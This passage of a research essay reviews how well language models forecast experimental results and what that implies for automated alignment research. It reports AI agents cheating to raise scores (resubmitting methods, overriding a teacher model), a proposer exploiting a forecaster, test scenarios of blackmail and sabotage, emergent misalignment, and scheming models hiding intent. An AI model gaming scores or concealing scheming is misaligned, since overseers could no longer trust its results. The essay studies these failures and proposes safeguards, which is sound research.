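The proposers beat the base rate but scored only 0.006 better than the fresh copies, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Their own reading and search therefore gave them no measurable advantage. This may partly reflect the design, as Kanke notes. Each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so it probably contained much of what the proposer had learned.

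The scores also depend on where the models set their thresholds. GPT-6 Astra's experiments passed only 20% of the time, and its score of 0.120 is 25% better than the 0.16 it would have earned by always predicting 20%. Claude Fable 5.1's experiments passed 55% of the time, and its score of 0.222 is only about 10% better than always predicting 55%. A missed threshold also doesn't mean that the hypothesis was wrong. Four plans for one paper tested whether a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size, and AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. The three plans with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, but the one with a threshold of 8 failed.

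The models also ranked their five experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model wrote first worked about as well as using its ranking.

Models produced all the labels in this study, including the judgements of whether an experiment was sound, valuable or new. Two of the three auditors were among the six models under test, and the study had no human baseline. The Brier scores depend less on these labels, because a rerun of the code determined whether a result had passed its threshold. But models also wrote that code. The auditors judged that 18% of the experiments implemented by Opus 5.5 were unsound, compared with 3% of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol.

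### Learning from past runs

Records of real experiments help models predict results much more than reading does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine research set-ups, including training models from scratch, improving trained models and making them run faster. Claude Opus 5 forecast the effects of new changes with and without these records in its prompt. Across five set-ups, records from the same set-up raised the average rank correlation between forecasts and results from 0.51 to 0.77.

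Records from other set-ups also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five ways of training small language models from scratch. The improvement was statistically clear in three of the five. But these records can mislead a forecaster that looks only for similar changes. One experiment changed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. A simple statistical method forecast a gain because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But this set-up already used Muon, and the change worsened results by 0.036 on the study's measure. Opus 5, given no records, forecast a loss of 0.035, presumably because it could take the existing recipe into account.

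In the set-up where Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, the weakest model with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning helped much less than records did. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting improved its rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89. Scoring 16 candidate changes with forecasts cost about $6, or about 5% of the cost of a typical experiment.

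Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found the same pattern when models predicted the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Adding three similar past runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. Running the models as agents, with code tools and sometimes a literature search, cost 2 to 18 times as much and changed their accuracy little. No forecaster could reliably spot runs that were going to fail. Excluding methods that relied on a sign used to define failure, the best one caught only 41% of failing runs when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

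### Too small or too large

Every model in Bansal and colleagues' test underestimated large changes. For ideas that improved a score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had forecast an average gain of only about 1.2σ. Simulated participants in social science, by contrast, exaggerate effects.

Much of this contrast comes from a difference in measurement. Bansal and colleagues measured how forecasts vary with the real changes, while Vivalt's slope for economics trials measures how results vary with the forecasts. Good forecasts vary less than results do, so on the first measure even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of only 0.49. Opus 5.5, which had that R², had a slope of 0.61. Dividing its R² by this slope gives its slope on Vivalt's measure, which is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. So when Opus 5.5 forecast one change to be 1σ larger than another, the results differed by only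 0.80σ on average.

| Forecasts | Forecast change per unit of real change | Real change per unit of forecast change |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, machine-learning ideas | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K3, machine-learning ideas | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra, economics trials | about 0.4 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 as simulated participants, survey experiments | about 1.3 | 0.56 |

The right-hand column is below 1 in every row, so shrinkage would improve all of these forecasts, including those that "underestimate". The simulated participants stand out in the left-hand column because their effects varied at least one and a half times as much as the real ones, while Opus 5.5's forecasts varied slightly less than the real changes.

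The forecasts for economics trials resemble those for machine learning, even though the trials studied people. This fits the untested idea that how the question is asked matters more than the subject. A model that is shown the current score and asked to predict the next one can stay close to the current score, which is sensible when it is unsure, but a model simulating a participant has no such starting point.

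When people choose ideas, errors in the highest forecasts matter most, and those forecasts tend to be too high. Under the bell-curve assumption, the highest of ten forecasts by Opus 5.5 would average about 1.34σ, while the corresponding idea would gain about 1.08σ.

Optimising proposals against the forecasts makes this much worse. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to other models and rewarded it according to GPT-6 Sol's forecasts, which drew on 100 real experiments. Early in training, the forecasts put 72% of pairs of proposals in the right order. By the end, this had fallen to 37%, which is worse than chance, because the proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For one small model, GPT-6 Sol forecast that a change to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights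 during training, would bring a gain of 0.7 to 1.25, but it actually caused a loss of 1.46 on the same scale. That change's share of the proposals for that model rose from 30% to 79%. In another version of the training, Lin and colleagues periodically ran the proposals with the highest forecasts and added the real results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt. The change's share then fell to 8%, and the forecasts still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at the end.

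## What this means for generating hypotheses in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Most of its experiments are machine-learning experiments that measure a model's behaviour. Language models already propose and run some of these experiments. Whether they should also decide which ones are worth running depends partly on how well they can predict the results.

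Suppose a researcher wants to stop a model from blackmailing people in a test scenario. She proposes fixes, such as training the model on stories about well-behaved AIs. She forecasts how much each fix would help, chooses which ones to test with the computing time she has, and runs those experiments. Then she updates her beliefs and proposes more fixes. An AI agent could take over any of these steps.

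The social-science evidence is almost entirely about forecasting. People had already thought of every study in those tests and judged it worth running, so a model that forecasts the results well may still be poor at thinking of studies. The machine-learning evidence, such as the selection rule based on R² and the results on TasteVal, covers choosing experiments as well as forecasting them. Most of what we know about proposing, running and updating in alignment research comes from projects in which agents did all three.

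### Alignment experiments that models proposed and ran

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes work on weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers. This resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

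The gains carried over only partly. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic thinks its simple scoring may be the reason, but also says the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they are given.

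In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent ranked a few candidate methods, wrote up its first choice and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

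The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above its true value by chance.

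| Step | Anthropic's weak-to-strong project | Chen, Wen and Kirchner's ten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Set the problem and the score | People | People |
| Propose | Agents, each with a different vague hint | Agents, after other agents had reviewed the literature |
| Forecast | Agents made cheap trial runs before large ones | Agents ranked a few candidates |
| Choose and run | Agents | Agents |
| Update | Agents, through a shared forum | Agents, through a forum and a leaderboard |
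| Catch cheating | People inspected and disqualified entries | Other models enforced rules that people wrote |

Agents cheated in both projects. In Anthropic's project, one agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and instructed the strong model to ignore its teacher and choose that answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

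The agents' proposals were also narrow. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, already the dominant approach in the literature. It isn't clear how much this matters. Anthropic found that without varied hints, its agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's project, the breadth of ideas was not linked to the score, and agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than the rest. When the team accepted only novel methods, benchmark scores stayed about as high. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

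Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised its score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising against that audit, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

In biology, too, researchers using Google's Co-Scientist set its objectives and decided which of its proposals to test, Thakur (2026) reports in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model to plan the best first experiment for an alignment proposal. The feedback comes from Claude Opus 4.5 acting as an expert critic, so the model learns which plans Claude approves of, and Claude could be wrong about which experiments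 are informative.

All of these projects had a score or a laboratory test to correct bad ideas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a larger programme that would have neither for its main result. Each generation of agents would help people align the next, and the main result would be an estimated probability that the new model is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. This forecast would be very hard to check because each generation provides only one outcome, and a scheming model would try to hide it.

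### Results that surprised researchers

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. When asked questions that had nothing to do with code, the models gave malicious advice, praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers now call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and the effect mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

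Before publishing the emergent misalignment results, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know them, and those researchers did not expect them. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, a member of the team, calls this a "little survey" and says he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect. When the paper came out, people on Twitter wrote that the result was obvious, and *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary, quotes Evans citing the survey in reply. Though small, the survey was useful because without it there would have been no way to tell whether people had predicted the result or only found it obvious afterwards.

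The effect later turned out to be inconsistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the original misalignment rate of 20% falls to 6% on 48 pre-registered questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, mostly the largest. Someone who generalized from the 2025 results and predicted the effect in all 12 would have been wrong about ten. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still an open question why such narrow training has such broad effects.

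Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe surprises in the other direction in *Teaching Claude Why*, where they tried to make a model behave better. They used fictional scenarios in which a model acting as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
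|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples resembled the tests least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet they worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times larger. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, while the advice examples gave the best overall audit result. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted that test-like training would lower the test score and still been wrong about whether it made the model safer.

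Small details mattered a lot. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. A forecaster given only a one-line description of the experiment could not have told the two versions apart.

### A direct test of forecasting misalignment

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether models can predict results like these from the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour before and after training, using multiple-choice questions with one bad answer. The forecaster estimated the probability that training would clearly increase a particular misbehaviour, and by more than harmless training does. Such an increase occurred in about 22% of the test cases.

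| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| The model about to receive the training | 0.45 | – |
| Best of 17 prompted frontier models | 0.65 | – |
| Open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four risk signals | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| The same signals combined by a regression | 0.80 | 0.134 |

The frontier models had probably read about emergent misalignment, but this didn't help them much in predicting where it would occur. The regression used four signals: how often the misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs, how strongly the training data pushes towards it, how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model chose the bad answers before training. An AI agent judged the data by searching through all 1,000 examples. With the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well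 as the regression, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that always predicting 22% would have scored better.

Chen, Lee and colleagues then used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real training set. The resulting models usually chose fewer bad answers, but in open-ended conversations the benefit was within the margin of error. As in *Teaching Claude Why*, doing well on the measure that researchers had optimised did not guarantee doing well on a broader one.

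In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before training could predict some of its alignment scores afterwards, so forecasters with access to a model's internals may make better predictions. Human forecasting skill needs testing too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict the results of six safety experiments before anyone ran them.

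### Two trials about AI that experts misjudged

Alignment researchers also need to know how AI affects its users, and experts have misjudged that too. METR (2026), a research institute that tests AI systems, reviews its 2025 trial, in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster.

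The answer may have changed within a year, so a correct forecast for early 2025 could have been a poor guide to 2026. In METR's next experiment, AI saved returning developers an estimated 18% of their time and new ones 4%, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the real savings are probably larger, because many developers were unwilling to do their most AI-friendly tasks without AI and kept them out of the study.

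The other trial tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work related to making a virus. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected from 77 people before the results were known.

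| Median forecast of the success rate | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The rates correspond to five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial measured the effect of language models imprecisely. By a simple calculation, the 95% interval for that effect is about −9 to +6 percentage points. The 15-point gap between the overall median forecasts would lie outside this interval even after the usual halving.

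The forecasters may have relied too much on test scores. A METR post on lessons from the trial (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That knowledge evidently didn't carry over to beginners doing the lab work. The forecasters may still have been right that the models help a little. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with language models did better in 16 of 17 other comparisons. Nobody in this study asked a model for a forecast, so it is evidence of how hard the question was to predict, not of how well models can predict.

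### Does skill in social science carry over?

There are good reasons to doubt that language models can predict alignment experiments as well as survey experiments. A model that forecasts a survey experiment was trained on reports of thousands of similar ones, and people respond to messages in much the same way from one year to the next. Alignment research has far fewer past studies. The models it studies also change every few months, and a forecaster's training data usually ends before the newest one exists. Evans says that insecure code causes emergent misalignment more reliably in stronger models, perhaps because weaker ones don't understand what is wrong with hiding a security hole. If so, results from older models could mislead a forecaster about newer ones.

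Alignment researchers can produce new evidence much faster than social scientists can. A few dozen economics trials take years, whereas Chen, Lee and colleagues produced more than 5,000 outcomes by training models on small datasets. Their forecaster's accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 outcomes. When models forecast other machine-learning experiments, records of past runs helped much more than extra reasoning. Researchers can also test an AI subject before the experiment or run it again afterwards, which is impossible with a survey population.

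There is some evidence that forecasts carry over between models. Chen, Lee and colleagues trained their forecaster on results from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with new datasets. Its AUC of 0.80 was about the same as when they split the models at random. But the five stronger models were still weaker than the AI systems making the forecasts, whereas researchers working on a new frontier model would need forecasts about a model stronger than the forecaster.

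A bigger problem is that every question in that benchmark was about a kind of misbehaviour that someone had already named and written 200 test questions for. Before 2025, models had no records of emergent misalignment to learn from. So the evidence supports using forecasts for variations on familiar experiments, such as which of 20 datasets is most likely to make a model deceptive. It gives little reason to trust forecasts of effects nobody has seen before, which are often the most important.

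### What a filter finds and what it misses

Suppose a model proposes 100 hypotheses, 10 of which are true, and a forecaster decides which ones to test. If it passes 70% of the true hypotheses and 20% of the false ones, the researcher runs 7 + 18 = 25 experiments and finds 7 true hypotheses. Testing 25 at random would find 2.5 on average.

Now suppose the true hypotheses are true for reasons the forecaster doesn't know about, so they look no more promising than the false ones. If it passes 20% of each, the researcher runs 2 + 18 = 20 experiments and finds two true hypotheses, no better than chance.

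| Filter | Experiments run | True hypotheses found | Found by as many random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 70% of true, 20% of false | 25 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Passes 70% of true, 30% of false | 34 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Half of the true ones are surprising | 22.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| All of the true ones are surprising | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The second row is roughly what Chen, Lee and colleagues' best forecaster would achieve, since it was 69.7% accurate on a test with equal numbers of yes and no outcomes. On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 48.8% and 51.0% without special training, so filtering with them would be about the same as filtering at random.

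Researchers can find it hard to notice that a filter is failing. The researcher in the last row sees two successes in 20 runs and could reasonably conclude, correctly, that only a tenth of the hypotheses in her field are true. But she doesn't learn that the other eight true hypotheses are among the 80 she discarded. Surprising hypotheses may also be worth more than the rest, because expected results rarely change how people train models.

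Filtering isn't always worth the risk. If each experiment takes 30 minutes, as in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's project, a researcher could run all 100 in 50 hours on a single chip. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner want forecasters for harder failures, which may appear only when an agent works for days and would need many long runs to measure. Forecasters would also have the fewest past results to learn from for those experiments.

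### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI tools can give scientists "illusions of understanding", in which they believe they understand more than they do. For example, researchers may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. The filter above could create this illusion, and so could the agents that tried hundreds of methods, nearly all of them variations on one idea from the literature.

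Researchers can also easily mistake a good prediction for an explanation. Chen, Lee and colleagues' forecaster predicts fairly well which datasets will corrupt a model, but researchers still disagree about why narrow training has broad effects. A laboratory with an accurate forecaster might feel less need to find out why, and would then be unprepared when a new kind of model did not follow the pattern.

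Vivalt's paper on economics trials offers a possible reply to Messeri and Crockett, though it doesn't discuss them. Vivalt argues that because wide forecast intervals mark the harder questions, researchers should concentrate on those whose answers could change a decision. Vivalt also asks what economists gain from studies that only modestly change what people already believed, and whether they should attempt more ambitious ones. Forecasts used this way would direct research towards questions with uncertain answers rather than away from them.

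This reply holds only if the forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated. An experiment with a 50% chance of a positive result gives one bit of information on average, while one with a 5% chance gives 0.29 bits, so a researcher following the forecasts would usually skip the second. But if results that the forecaster rates at 5% actually happen 20% of the time, the second experiment gives 0.72 bits. Before 2025, most researchers would probably have given emergent misalignment about a 5% chance. Even when a 5% forecast is correct, the experiment may be worth running if a positive result would change how every laboratory trains its models.

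Vivalt's evidence comes from economics, and the alignment evidence is mixed. The trained forecaster from Chen, Lee and colleagues gave probabilities that were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for prompted frontier models. Messeri and Crockett's warning therefore applies most strongly to the easiest method, asking a chatbot which ideas look promising.

### Working with fallible forecasts

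The simplest safeguard is to log a forecast before every run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents already had to freeze a description of each method before seeing its result, so that they couldn't change their reasons afterwards. The description had to cover the motivation, data and training settings, but not the expected score. Adding a predicted score and an 80% interval would have taken almost no extra work and produced 1,601 forecasts to check. Many would have concerned near-identical methods, so they would be weaker evidence than 1,601 independent forecasts, but they would still show whether the agents' predictions were more accurate than using the average of their past results as the forecast.

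Agents should forecast the result that matters as well as the score they are optimising. For a new training method, they should predict both the benchmark score and the result of a separate audit that they can't see. A project that logged both would find out how often a gain on one fails to appear on the other. Forecasters should also see a sample of the training data, given how much one rewriting step changed the results in *Teaching Claude Why*.

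Some runs should test hypotheses the filter rejected, to check whether the filter works. Suppose the researcher with 25 runs spends five of them on rejected hypotheses picked at random. If the filter is good, three of the 75 rejected hypotheses are true, so the five runs find 0.2 on average, and she gives up 1.4 of her expected seven finds. If the filter is useless, one in ten of the rejected hypotheses is true, and the five runs find 0.5 on average. She can't tell from one batch which filter she has, because the chance of at least one find is 19% with the good filter and 42% with the useless one. Over ten batches, she would expect two finds from 50 such runs with the good filter and five with the useless one. The picks have to be random, because choosing the rejected ideas she likes best would add her own judgment as a second filter.

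Researchers should not rely on a single model both to propose hypotheses and to filter them. Agents that start from the same literature tend to propose the same methods, and a copy of the same model is unlikely to notice what they all missed. Giving agents different starting points is an easy remedy, and it helped in Anthropic's project. On rTaste, models that had read only the plans forecast results about as well as the model that had designed the experiments, so a team loses little accuracy by using a different company's model for the forecast.

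People should forecast results too, before they see the model's answer. Betley and colleagues needed only a small survey to show that their result was surprising, and any team could ask a few colleagues what they expect before a major run. Over time, these surveys would also show where people forecast better than models, which we know almost nothing about for alignment experiments.

Developers should also recheck a forecaster's accuracy when experiments move to a new model. They can rerun a few dozen past experiments on that model and compare the results with the old forecasts before relying on new ones. If the forecasts are also used to reward an agent for its proposals, the forecaster has to receive fresh results regularly, because agents otherwise learn to propose whatever the forecaster overrates.

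Results far outside the forecast interval are worth checking because they may come from a bug, cheating or chance. Rerunning the experiment with a different random seed and checking the code will catch many of these cases. A result that holds up is a good basis for the next round of hypotheses, because the forecaster could not have proposed it from the information it had.
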